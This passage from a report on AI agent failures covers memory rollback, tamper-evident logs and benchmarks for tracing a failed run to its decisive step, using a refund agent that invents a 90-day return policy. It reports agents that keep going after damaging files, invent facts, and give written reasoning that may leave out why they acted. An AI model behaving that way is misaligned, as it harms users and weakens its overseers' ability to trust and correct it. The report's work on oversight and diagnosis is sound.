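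Saving milestones and keeping a plan added only 1.9 percentage points. The largest gain came when the agent could consult a detailed record of its earlier work. The next-best method, which periodically condensed the agent's history, fixed 74.0% of the bugs. With this model, agents using the full system made an average of 110.7 tool calls per task, compared with 84.1 for that method, so some of the improvement may come from the extra work. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, the gain over the same method was smaller. GPT-5 answered 83.4% of questions correctly with the full system and 81.5% with the condensing method.

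These results support keeping an organised history, but they provide little evidence about undoing a false entry, because Wu and colleagues never planted one and asked the agent to return to an earlier state. Their system may even carry some errors forward, since it bases each new progress summary partly on the previous one. *Lore* (2026) classes the system as working memory for use within a session, although Wu and colleagues also intend it to carry work between sessions.

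Research on files provides better evidence that agents can undo their mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filesystem that takes snapshots as the agent works, shows it which files each command changed, and lets it restore an earlier state. Agents using it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the agent mistook the harmful change for part of the task, but the filesystem held the change back so that the user could still reject it.

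The 90-day line resembles those 3 cases. A plausible sentence about returns looks like any other memory entry, so it is harder to spot in a list of changes than an unexpectedly deleted file. Recovery also depends on which changes were tracked. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes a feature that tracks changes made with three editing tools, but Zhong and colleagues point out that agents also change files by running shell commands, which can have effects that neither the agent nor the user sees.

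### Finding the right version from a request

Customers and shop staff don't usually know version numbers, so Su and colleagues designed ChronoMem to accept requests such as "go back to when the return window was 30 days". The software searches the short descriptions of what changed in each version, once by keyword and once by embedding. It then combines the two rankings by giving each version a score:

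score = 1 ÷ (60 + keyword rank) + 1 ÷ (60 + embedding rank)

The constant 60 is a common choice, which favours versions that do reasonably well in both searches. A version ranked fifth in both searches gets a score of 0.031, while one ranked first by keyword and fiftieth by embedding gets 0.025. Finally, a stronger ranking model compares the best candidates with the request and chooses one.

The researchers tested this on two sets of long interactions, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench, which they adapted because neither was designed for rollbacks. On LoCoMo, the software chose exactly the right version in 20.5% of cases, compared with 12.0% without the final ranking model. Its choice was within two versions of the right one in 31.2% of cases, and the right version was among its top five candidates in 38.9%.

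Results were better on MemoryAgentBench, but the software still got an exact match less than half the time. Su and colleagues report 33.4% for exact matches and 60.2% for the top five in their results table, but 39.4% and 65.2% in the text, and they don't explain the difference.

The test was harder than real use in one way, because requests could not mention dates, sessions or version numbers, and an operator who has found the 90-day line can often see when the agent wrote it. It was also easier, because the researchers threw out any request that could refer to more than one point in the history, and real requests are often that vague. If the operator knows when an error was written, looking up the version before it would be safer than having software interpret a description.

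### Why telling the model to forget works badly

An operator could leave the memory as it is and tell the model to ignore everything after a certain point. Su and colleagues compared this with restoring an earlier version. They gave the agent the full history, requested a return to an earlier state, and then asked questions about that state. They used three small open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters.

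| Score after the rollback request (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, LoCoMo | Qwen2.5-7B, LoCoMo | Mistral-7B, LoCoMo | Llama-3.1-8B, MemoryAgentBench | Qwen2.5-7B, MemoryAgentBench | Mistral-7B, MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Instruction with the full history | 19.3 | 20.6 | 13.5 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 14.9 |
| Retrieval of relevant entries | 28.9 | 27.1 | 19.4 | 35.5 | 34.2 | 31.0 |
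| ChronoMem | 36.1 | 38.5 | 31.3 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 44.6 |

The LoCoMo scores are F1 scores, which measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with the correct answer's. The MemoryAgentBench scores measure accuracy on one group of questions. Restoring a version gave the best result with every model on both benchmarks. It also produced better summaries of the earlier history, but their scores were low. On MemoryAgentBench, Llama's summaries scored 13%, against 8% for the best alternative.

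Restoring memory works better than telling the model to ignore recent information, because it removes the later text. If the refund agent reads both "30 days" and "90 days" and has only the instruction, it must work out whether each entry came before or after the boundary, and it must do this correctly for every entry it uses. Retrieval has a similar weakness, since a search of the whole memory can return a later entry that closely matches the question.

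Instructions probably work better than the 2.3% score suggests. The same model scored 19.3% when it received an instruction along with the full history, so much of the gap may be due to missing information. Su and colleagues did not test larger models or reasoning models. Larger models may follow such instructions better, and so may reasoning models, since Qwen3's did well in Sinha and colleagues' adding test.

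Their tables also have no condition in which the operator gave the correct version number, so it's unclear how many of ChronoMem's wrong answers came from restoring the wrong version and how many from a weak model misreading the right one.

A more basic limit is that the experiment tested whether an agent can act as if it were at an earlier time. The information it had to disregard was mostly newer, not false. A shop that removes the 90-day line wants the agent to keep everything else it has learned since, but an agent that did so would score worse on this test.

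### Keeping the evidence

ChronoMem's rollback deletes every version after the chosen one, which Su and colleagues compare to Git's "reset" command. In the refund example, it deletes versions 3 to 5, including the snapshots showing that the agent had the 90-day rule in memory when it approved later refunds. A reviewer needs those snapshots to work out which payments may have relied on the rule. The rollback procedure has no step that deletes the log of writes, so the shop could probably rebuild the deleted versions from it, but Su and colleagues don't describe how.

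Deleting later versions also makes a wrong choice difficult to reverse. If the software goes back too far, it discards true entries, and if it doesn't go back far enough, it keeps the false one. Since it chose a wrong version in about four out of five cases on LoCoMo, it shouldn't delete anything until a person has confirmed the choice. Even a list of five candidates would have left out the right version in more than half of cases.

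A safer design saves the rollback as a new version. Rolling back from version 5 to version 2 would create version 6, with the same content as version 2. Versions 3 to 5 would stay in the history, where a reviewer could read them but the agent couldn't. Umbraco, which makes content management software, handles rollbacks in its AI tools this way. Google's session rewind likewise keeps the undone requests in its log for debugging and audits.

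Keeping every old version of an agent's memory can conflict with privacy, for instance when a customer asks the shop to delete her address. Anthropic lets developers remove the text of an old version while keeping the record of who changed it and when. A reviewer could see that an entry existed but could not read it, so before redacting the text, the shop should record which decisions relied on the entry.

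### What a rollback leaves undone

A rollback can begin only after someone has noticed the error, and agents are poor at noticing their own. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents damaging files or leaking data. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These reports are not a representative sample, but a false memory entry is usually harder to notice than a missing file.

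When an error repeats slowly, detecting it sooner prevents far more wrong actions than restoring memory faster. If an agent issues 20 wrong refunds a month, finding the false line in its memory a week earlier would prevent about five of them, while cutting rollback time from an hour to five minutes would rarely prevent one.

Restoring an agent's memory does not reverse the payments it has made. Google's documentation for session rewind leaves developers to restore any external system that a tool has changed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an external effect such as a payment. It found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and the ability to undo external effects was rarer still. An agent can undo an external effect only if the software recorded the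 necessary details at the time. For a refund, these include the payment's reference number and the memory version the agent used.

Some effects can't be undone. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a leaked password that an attacker has already read. The shop could perhaps ask customers to return the money, but it might reasonably decide that the lost goodwill would outweigh the money recovered.

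Restoring version 2 also removes the agent's record of the refunds it has paid since that version. Pakhomov and colleagues' agents did better with a truthful note about a mistake than with a record that hid it, so the operator should add an entry to the restored memory, such as "The return window is 30 days; refunds approved under a 90-day rule between 3 March and 10 April need review".

Prompts and tools may also have changed since the restored version was saved. For example, if version 2 contains instructions for a refund tool that the shop has since replaced, the restored agent would follow instructions that no longer work. Umbraco warns that a rollback may fail if the old version refers to something that no longer exists, such as a deleted connection to an outside service, and that rolling back a connection doesn't restore its access keys.

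To avoid mismatches, an operator would have to record which prompt, tools and memory were in use together. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* covers the first two. It advises developers to keep versions of prompts and tool permissions, mark one version as known to work, and practise restoring it every quarter, with a target of under five minutes. Marking a working version helps because the last version before a failure may also have been faulty. AWS reports no measurements of how much this helps.

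### Storage, delay and the missing trial

Saving a full snapshot after every write takes a lot of space. If the memory only grows and each write adds one entry, *n* writes produce snapshots containing *n*(*n* + 1)/2 entries in total. With 200-byte entries, a log of 10,000 writes takes 2 megabytes, while the snapshots take about 10 gigabytes. Taking a snapshot after every hundredth write would reduce this to about 100 megabytes, and the software would repeat at most 99 writes to reach a version in between. Per-entry revisions also use little space because changing an entry copies only that entry.

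Su and colleagues promise an analysis of ChronoMem's overhead but give no figures for storage or delay. Its database handles one write at a time, and they didn't test it with many users saving and restoring at once. This limit would hardly affect a single assistant with its own memory, but it might affect a company with hundreds of agents writing to a shared memory. For files, Zhong and colleagues report a negligible slowdown with hundreds of snapshots.

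A shop would most want to know how many wrong refunds versioned memory prevents. To measure this, researchers would have to compare the same agents' errors with and without versioning, including how long people took to notice each one. Neither Su and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues made this comparison, and the product documentation from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI contains no such results. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the retailer Rakuten reduced its agents' first-pass errors by 97%, but this is a customer's claim about memory in general, not versioning. The announcement doesn't explain how Rakuten counted the errors or whether it ever rolled anything back.

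## Can a later review find the decision that went wrong?

A reviewer with a full record of a failed run can often tell which part of the system was at fault, but finding the exact step is much harder. The best automatic methods of 2026 pick the right step in about half of naturally occurring failures, and far less often in long runs. The results also depend heavily on what the operator recorded.

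### What the record has to hold

Suppose the shop notices the refund for the 75-day-old purchase while checking its accounts. The chat transcript contains the agent's message approving the refund, but not the memory entry the agent relied on. The shop needs to know what the agent received at each step as well as what it wrote.

| What to record | What it settles in the refund case |
|---|---|
| The model's complete input at each step | Whether the agent had the return policy when it decided |
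| The model, its settings and the prompt version | Whether any of these changed just before the first bad refund |
| Documents retrieved, with their versions | Whether the agent read an outdated policy |
| Memory entries read and written, with the session that wrote each one | Where the 90-day line came from and which refunds relied on it |
| Tool calls, with their arguments, results and status | Whether the payment went through, and for how much |
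| The time of each step and the agent that took it | The order of events when several agents work together |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much these details help. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had people label the step responsible for each failure. A language model that could search the complete record found that step in 30% of runs. It found the step in 19% of runs without the agents' inputs, and in 17% without the inputs or the description of the system. Accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%. The search is hard because the runs are long. *ReCast* (2026) reports an average of 25.1 steps in 175 of them.

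A full record is large and sensitive. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that a long task can produce more than 100,000 tokens of text, most of it irrelevant to any one failure. Raw logs also lack a common format, although OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, now includes conventions for agents. The record would include customers' names, addresses and complaints, so the shop has to decide who may read it and for how long.

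### Protecting the record, and the legal duty to keep one

A reviewer also needs to know that nobody has edited the log since the failure. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code, called a hash, computed from the text of the entry before it. If someone alters an entry from 3 March, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. That person could hide the change by recomputing every later hash, so the shop should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the system, such as an auditor.

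This method reveals an edit but can't undo it, and it can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the refund tool returned a false success message, the log would preserve that message.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how the systems worked and spot risks. High-risk systems include those used in hiring and in judging creditworthiness. The EU postponed this requirement shortly before it was due to take effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

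A refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Article 12 is also worded generally and doesn't list prompts, retrieved documents or memory entries, so a compliant log could still lack what a reviewer needs.

### Why running the agent again may not reproduce the decision

With ordinary software, a developer can often reproduce a fault by repeating the input. But a language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request might therefore lead the agent to invent a 90-day window on one run and open the policy on the next. The runs then diverge further because different tool calls return different results.

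The agent's environment may have changed too. The order now has a refund against it, the shop may have rewritten its policy, and the provider may have replaced the model. Huo and colleagues point out that a developer who can't reproduce a failure may be unable to tell whether it came from a real defect, chance or the environment.

Repeated runs can still measure how prone the agent is to an error. If the shop restores the recorded input and runs the agent 100 times, it might find that the agent invents a return window in 30 of them. But the shop needs the original record to establish what the agent did on the day.

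### The earliest step that could have saved the run

Researchers call the search for the responsible step failure attribution. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, define that step by asking what would have happened if the agent had got it right. Writing *g* for the correct result, their definition is:

H(τ) = { t : y(τ) ≠ g and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = g }

decisive step = the smallest t in H(τ)

Here τ is the trajectory and y(τ) is its result. The researcher gets τ⁽ᵗ⁾ by replacing step t with a correct version and letting the later steps follow from it. H(τ) is the set of steps whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the decisive step is the earliest of them.

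Take the first refund, for the kettle bought 60 days earlier under a 30-day policy. The correct result is that the agent refuses.

| Step | What the agent did | Corrected version | Result after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found that the customer bought the kettle 60 days ago | Already correct | Refund paid |
| 2 | Wrote that the return window is 90 days | Opens the policy and writes 30 days | Refund refused |
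| 3 | Concluded that the purchase qualifies | Checks the policy and concludes that it doesn't | Refund refused |
| 4 | Called the refund tool | Doesn't call it | Refund refused |
| 5 | Told the customer her money was on its way | Tells her the refund was a mistake | Refund already paid |

H(τ) contains steps 2, 3 and 4, so the decisive step is the earliest, step 2. A correction only at step 4 would stop this payment but leave the 90-day figure in the session, and the agent could still save it to memory.

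Other researchers would sometimes choose a different step. Suppose a separate payments agent must check each refund against the policy at step 4. Chen and colleagues would blame step 4, because the run was recoverable until the payments agent failed to do its job. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, look for the first failure from which the agents never recover. In one run, the step labelled as the failure in an earlier benchmark was one the agents later recovered from by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. Barke and colleagues instead blamed a later step, where the coordinating agent hallucinated a file path.

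Blaming step 2 suggests making the agent open the policy, while blaming step 4 suggests fixing the payments check. The shop would probably want to do both, but a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark the other wrong.

### The first benchmark, Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer research questions, mostly with web searches and files. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their runs have at most ten steps. People designed the other system, Magentic-One, by hand, and its runs have up to 130 steps.

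Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. This gives some idea of how long manual review would take at a company with hundreds of failures a week.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same answers in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left. The table averages the results over both kinds of system and over runs with and without the correct answer to the research question.

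| Method | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| All at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step by step | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Binary search | 40.5 | 13.6 |

No single method was best at identifying both the agent at fault and the step where it went wrong. Reading everything helped the model identify the agent, but the model then named the right step less often than a random choice would have. Reading step by step gave the best step accuracy, though it was still poor. On the long Magentic-One runs, this method found the exact step only 7% to 9% of the time.

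The all-at-once method does better if the reviewer needs only an approximate location. On Magentic-One runs, its answer was within five steps of the right one 43% of the time, compared with 34% for step-by-step reading. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. Even an unreliable judge can therefore help a developer decide which part of a system to improve, as long as it reviews many failures and its mistakes aren't all biased toward the same part.

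The low scores reflect gaps in the data as well as the model's ability. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not what they received, and Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably attributed from the agents' output alone.

### AgentHallu and the hard cases

AgentHallu, published in January 2026, focuses on runs that ended in a plausible but wrong answer, so it is the benchmark closest to the refund case. It contains 693 trajectories from seven agent systems, 443 with a hallucination and 250 without. The trajectories average 7.6 steps and cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, assistant tasks and tool use.

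Liu and colleagues tested 13 models. Each model read the question and the trajectory, decided whether the trajectory contained a hallucination, and named the step responsible. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated trajectories, against 8.7% for random choice. The eight open models averaged 10.9%. GPT-5 found the right step in 40.3% of hallucinated trajectories with five steps or fewer, but in only 23.9% of those with eleven or more.

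Accuracy also depended on the type of error. On average, the five proprietary models found 54.9% of reasoning errors but only 11.6% of tool-use errors, such as calling the wrong tool, supplying a wrong argument or leaving out a necessary call. Missing calls, such as the refund agent's failure to open the policy, may be especially hard to find because no step in the log contains the mistake.

The annotators initially agreed on the responsible step in 85.4% of tool-use cases, their highest rate in any field, compared with 77.9% of all cases. The models' low score on tool use therefore probably reflects a real weakness rather than unusually ambiguous tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble tracking how each call changes the state of the environment.

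These models would score higher than 41.1% on an ordinary mix of failures, because Liu and colleagues removed the easy cases. They left out trajectories with only one or two valid steps and runs that ended without an answer. They also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B judge every trajectory, and removed those where all four agreed on both the verdict and the step. All four were also among the 13 models tested, so the benchmark excludes many cases they would have got right.

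The models also weren't given the correct answer, whereas a reviewer investigating a wrong refund already knows what the outcome should have been. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, supplying the correct answer raised step accuracy from 26.1% to 30.3%. Prompting can help more, as when GPT-5 read AgentHallu's trajectories one step at a time and its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, though it used more than three times as many tokens.

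### Checking each step against a rule

AgentRx, a method by Barke and colleagues, looks for an agent's mistake by checking its steps against a set of constraints. A language model writes the constraints after reading the tool descriptions, the company's policy if there is one, and the trajectory so far. Each constraint has a test and a condition for when it applies. Ordinary code runs the test where possible, and a language model judges the rest. Another model then reads the violations along with the trajectory and picks the step where the agent went wrong.

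In one example, a shop's agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the options in the tool's result and compared the count with the agent's claim. For the refund agent, a constraint might require it to open the policy before stating any return window, and step 2 would violate that constraint.

Barke and colleagues tested the method on 170 failed runs, using GPT-5 by default.

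| Failed runs | Right step, judge alone (%) | Right step, best AgentRx version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (39) | 29.9 | 42.7 |
| Cloud incidents (42) | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| Mixed, from earlier benchmarks (45) | 51.9 | 61.5 |

The method is promising for a shop because its largest gain was in retail, the only one of the first three settings with a written policy. The table slightly overstates the results because it gives the best of several versions for each setting. On the cloud incidents, the best version used a checklist of failure types and no generated constraints. The runs there had a median of three steps, which also explains the high scores.

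A review can find a real violation and still misdiagnose the failure. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent hallucinated that a PDF had downloaded successfully and based its plan on that. AgentRx focused on step 51, where a safety filter had blocked the system, and missed the hallucinated download that caused the problem. The cheaper version of AgentRx costs about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

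The human labels in this study are consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that most failures start with something other than an invented fact. Invented or unjustifiably altered information was the critical failure in about 17 of the 170 runs, and misread tool output in about 52 (counts calculated from the published percentages).

### Learning what a normal run looks like

Constraints and judges require a language model to reason about every failure, which is slow and expensive. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, instead train a small model on successful runs, which need no labels for individual steps. Their method, OAT, converts each step into a list of numbers taken from inside a language model and learns how these numbers usually change during a successful run. In a failed run, it predicts the numbers for each step and flags the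 steps that differ most from the prediction.

OAT needed only 100 successful runs for training and was 200 to 5,000 times faster than prompting a language model. Yeh and colleagues report that it also identified faulty steps better than the prompting methods they tried. But an unusual step isn't always wrong, and a wrong step such as "The return window is 90 days" may look ordinary because it closely resembles what the agent would write in a successful run.

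Later tests were less favourable. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, ran OAT on Who&When with the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. OAT found the decisive step in 16.7% of the short runs and 10.1% of the long ones. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, since OAT is meant to flag a set of steps and this test accepted only one.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, SOAP, reached 47.6% and 34.5% with the same model. It learns from failed runs that aren't labelled with the decisive step, although its developers used some labelled runs to choose its settings. SOAP deals with a common problem in reviewing failures, which is that the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. For example, a plausible wrong argument may be followed by error messages and failed retries, and a method that scores each step separately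 will tend to pick one of the retries as the decisive step.

SOAP therefore passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps:

revised score = step's own score + γ × average score of the later steps that depend on it

The average gives more weight to steps that depend more on the earlier one, as measured by the language model's attention, which is how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text. The setting γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the invented return window at step 2 has a score of 3 and the payment at step 4 has a score of 4. If the steps that depend on step 2 average 4 and those that depend on step 4 average 1, a γ of 0.5 raises step 2's score to 5 and step 4's to 4.5, which makes step 2 the main suspect.

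### Following a false fact through the run

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the links between steps explicit. A language model first links each step to the earlier steps it used, such as a tool result to the request that produced it, or a calculation to the figure it took from a web page. It then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements and follows the links to find where their information came from and what it affected. Finally, it chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run. For long runs, the model reads one segment in full at a time, with summaries of the others.

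In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, an agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out of its comparison, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. Like the human annotators, DeFA identified step 16 as the error, because the comparison omitted a film that the table had correctly listed. In the refund case, the links would lead from the payment back to the 90-day figure at step 2, which has no link to a policy document.

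Deng and colleagues compared eight methods on all 184 Who&When runs, using three models from 2026. These are some of the results.

| Right step on Who&When (%) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| Step by step | 27.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Binary search | 31.5 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| AgentRx | 38.6 | 35.9 | 39.7 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 48.9 | 50.0 |

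DeFA found more of the decisive steps than the other methods did with every model. Much of its advantage seems to come from the links between suspect steps. When Deng and colleagues removed the links but kept the same suspect steps, accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. AgentRx is at some disadvantage in this comparison because it looks for the first unrecoverable failure, which isn't always the step that Who&When's annotators chose.

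DeFA still does poorly on long runs, finding the right step only 17.2% of the time on runs of 33 to 130 steps. The simplest method, all-at-once, does almost as well as DeFA if a person will read the surrounding steps anyway. With GLM-5.2, its answer was within three steps of the right one in 68.5% of runs, compared with 71.7% for DeFA. But most of these runs have ten steps or fewer, so a margin of three steps on either side covers much of the log.

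DeFA scored much higher, between 76.3% and 80.3%, on 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. This is mainly because the benchmark is easier, since even the all-at-once method scored between 68.3% and 71.7%. The benchmark's creators planted errors in the runs, and these may stand out more than errors an agent makes itself. *BLADE* (2026), which tests another attribution method, also removed background data that revealed where the errors were. Any test that kept this data would produce inflated scores.

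### How 2026 frontier models do

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tested five of the strongest commercial models of 2026 on Who&When, prompting them directly instead of using these elaborate methods.

| Right step (%) | Short runs | Long Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 |
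| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8 | 35.7 |

These results are far better than GPT-4o's in 2025. Across both columns, GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in about 47% of runs, close to DeFA's results with other models. A better model may therefore help about as much as a better method, and combining the two could help more, but Deng and colleagues didn't run DeFA on any of these five models.

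The differences between the models are too small to rank them. Judging by the percentages, the test used only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the long runs by one case. Who&When has been public since 2025, and newer models may have seen its labels in training. AgentHallu's published results cover no model newer than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so it's unclear how much its gap has narrowed.

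### When several errors combine

The definition of a decisive step assumes that correcting one step can make a failed run succeed. Suppose the refund agent makes two errors with the 60-day-old kettle: it misreads the purchase date as 20 days ago and invents the 90-day window. If the shop corrects only the date, 60 days is still within the invented 90-day window, and if it corrects only the window, the misread 20 days is still within the real 30-day one. The agent pays the refund either way, so H(τ) is empty.

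The answer depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps are also corrected. Correcting the date would then be enough, because the agent would go on to read the policy properly. But the same assumption could make a harmless early slip look decisive, since every later error would be corrected too. If the agent instead continues on its own, it may make the second error again.

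Runs with several errors are common. Barke and colleagues' annotators marked 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs, and 68% of the runs had at least two. Yeh and colleagues therefore count every error that contributed to the failure and that no later step corrected, even if fixing it alone wouldn't have made the run succeed. Both of the refund agent's errors would count under this rule. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a benchmark with combined faults in a clinical rehabilitation system and a trading system, and counts an answer as correct only if it lists every fault and no others.

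*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several valid explanations, and that models have looked bad at attribution largely because benchmarks accept only one. Disagreements between human annotators suggest that this is probably part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be all of it. Before any discussion, AgentHallu's annotators named the same step 77.9% of the time, far more often than the best model matched the step they finally chose, although the annotators also had the correct answers and worked solutions to help them.

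A list of contributing errors is more useful to a shop than a single cause, because the shop can fix both how the agent reads dates and how it looks up the policy without deciding which one caused the mistake.

### What the agent wrote about its reasons

A trajectory usually includes the agent's written thoughts, but these may not fully explain its decision. The model produces them in the same way as any other output, and nothing ensures that they mention everything that affected the decision. Suppose the agent wrote "The purchase is within 90 days, so I'll approve the refund", but the customer had also threatened to post a bad review. The agent might have approved the refund partly because of the threat without mentioning it. Some providers also supply only a summary of the model's reasoning, which gives the reviewer even less to examine.

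Zheng and colleagues found a related gap in models reviewing failures. They trained simple classifiers to find the failing step from the internal activity of small open models. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs, while the model itself named it in only 14.3% with the best of three prompts. Some of the classifier's advantage came from training on labelled examples, but the result still suggests that a model's written answer can leave out information present in its internal activity. The experiment didn't test whether an agent's thoughts leave out the reasons for its own actions.

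To find out whether the threat mattered, the shop could run the agent many times from the recorded input, with and without the threat, and compare how often it pays. If it pays in 80% of runs with the threat and 20% without, the threat had a large effect, regardless of what the agent wrote.

The written thoughts are still a good place to start. A reviewer can search the log for the first mention of "90 days", then check whether any document, memory entry or tool result before that point contains the figure. If none does, and the log has no call that opened the policy, the reviewer has good evidence that the agent made up the figure at that step, even if its full reasons for paying remain unknown.

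## Does finding the error help to repair it and prevent its return?

Finding the error makes some failures repairable. In tests from 2025 and 2026, agents that reran a failed task with the suspected step corrected succeeded in 18% to 49% of attempts. But the error can remain in the agent's memory even after a rerun gives the correct answer. In one experiment, it came back in about a quarter of the cases that the repair had fixed. Saving lessons from past failures has helped agents with later tasks, though in one 2026 test the gain was only one to four percentage points.

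### What the shop has to repair

Suppose the shop's reviewer has traced the refund for the 75-day-old purchase to the 90-day line in the agent's memory. The shop needs to correct its decision on that purchase, remove the 90-day line and anything the agent has since based on it, and stop the agent from inventing another rule, perhaps about who pays the postage. Huo and colleagues distinguish between correcting a mistake in the current run and preventing the agent from repeating it. Long-term memory adds the task of cleaning up what the agent stored in between.

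Doing one of these jobs can leave the others undone. If the agent reads the policy and reruns the task, it will refuse the refund, but the 90-day line may still be in memory when the next customer writes in. If the shop deletes the line, the agent may invent the same figure again, because it still answers questions about policies it hasn't read.

### Correcting a step and running the rest again

A diagnosis is only a guess until someone corrects the suspected step and sees whether the run then succeeds. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, automated this test in four stages:

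1. A language model splits the log into attempts, each starting where the agents made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names the step that probably caused the failure and explains why.
3. It writes a correction, which is either a new plan or a clearer instruction from the coordinating agent to one of its helpers.
4. The software restores the saved state from just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue.

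The researchers ran each correction three times, because the agents behave differently from run to run. They used GPT-4o both to power the agents and to diagnose their failures.

| Tasks | Failed tasks | Attempts corrected | Reruns that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 26 | 72 | 17.6 |
| GAIA, all levels | 26 | 99 | 17.6 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 26 | 63 | 27.5 |
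| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 214 | 198 | 49.0 |

The percentages count reruns, and one failed task could account for several, so they don't show what share of the failed tasks the method repaired. The method produced no correction to test for 73 of the 214 failed mathematics tasks.

Ma and colleagues also used the reruns to check each diagnosis. They counted a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeeded, and as refuted if the agents carried out the correction but made little progress. Across GAIA tasks of all levels, they confirmed 16% of the diagnoses and refuted 21%. Most of the rest were inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't carried out the correction. In one case, the browsing agent was supposed to jump to the foot of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down a single screen. After the developers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling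 of PDFs, the method solved three previously inconclusive tasks.

### Is it the correction or the second try?

An agent may succeed on a second try by chance, so a fair test would compare reruns with the correction to reruns from the same step without it. Ma and colleagues' main results don't include this comparison. The omission matters most for mathematics, where the agents solved 91% of the 2,400 problems the first time. Some of the 214 failures were probably slips that any second try would have fixed.

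The web research tasks give a rough estimate of how often a plain retry succeeds. An agent system had already failed the 57 tasks in the AssistantBench and all-level GAIA sets in the Who&When benchmark. When Ma and colleagues ran the same system on them again from the start, it solved 5, or 9%. Corrected reruns succeeded about twice as often, which suggests that the corrections helped somewhat, although the comparison is inexact because those reruns resumed partway through.

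Criticism at the end of a run repaired none of the 26 GAIA failures, whether a model criticised and rewrote the final answer or the agents received the criticism and had one more round to act on it. The comparison favoured DoVer, which could try about four corrections per task and ran each three times. Still, the result makes sense, because by the end of a long run the agents may have spent dozens of steps on the wrong page.

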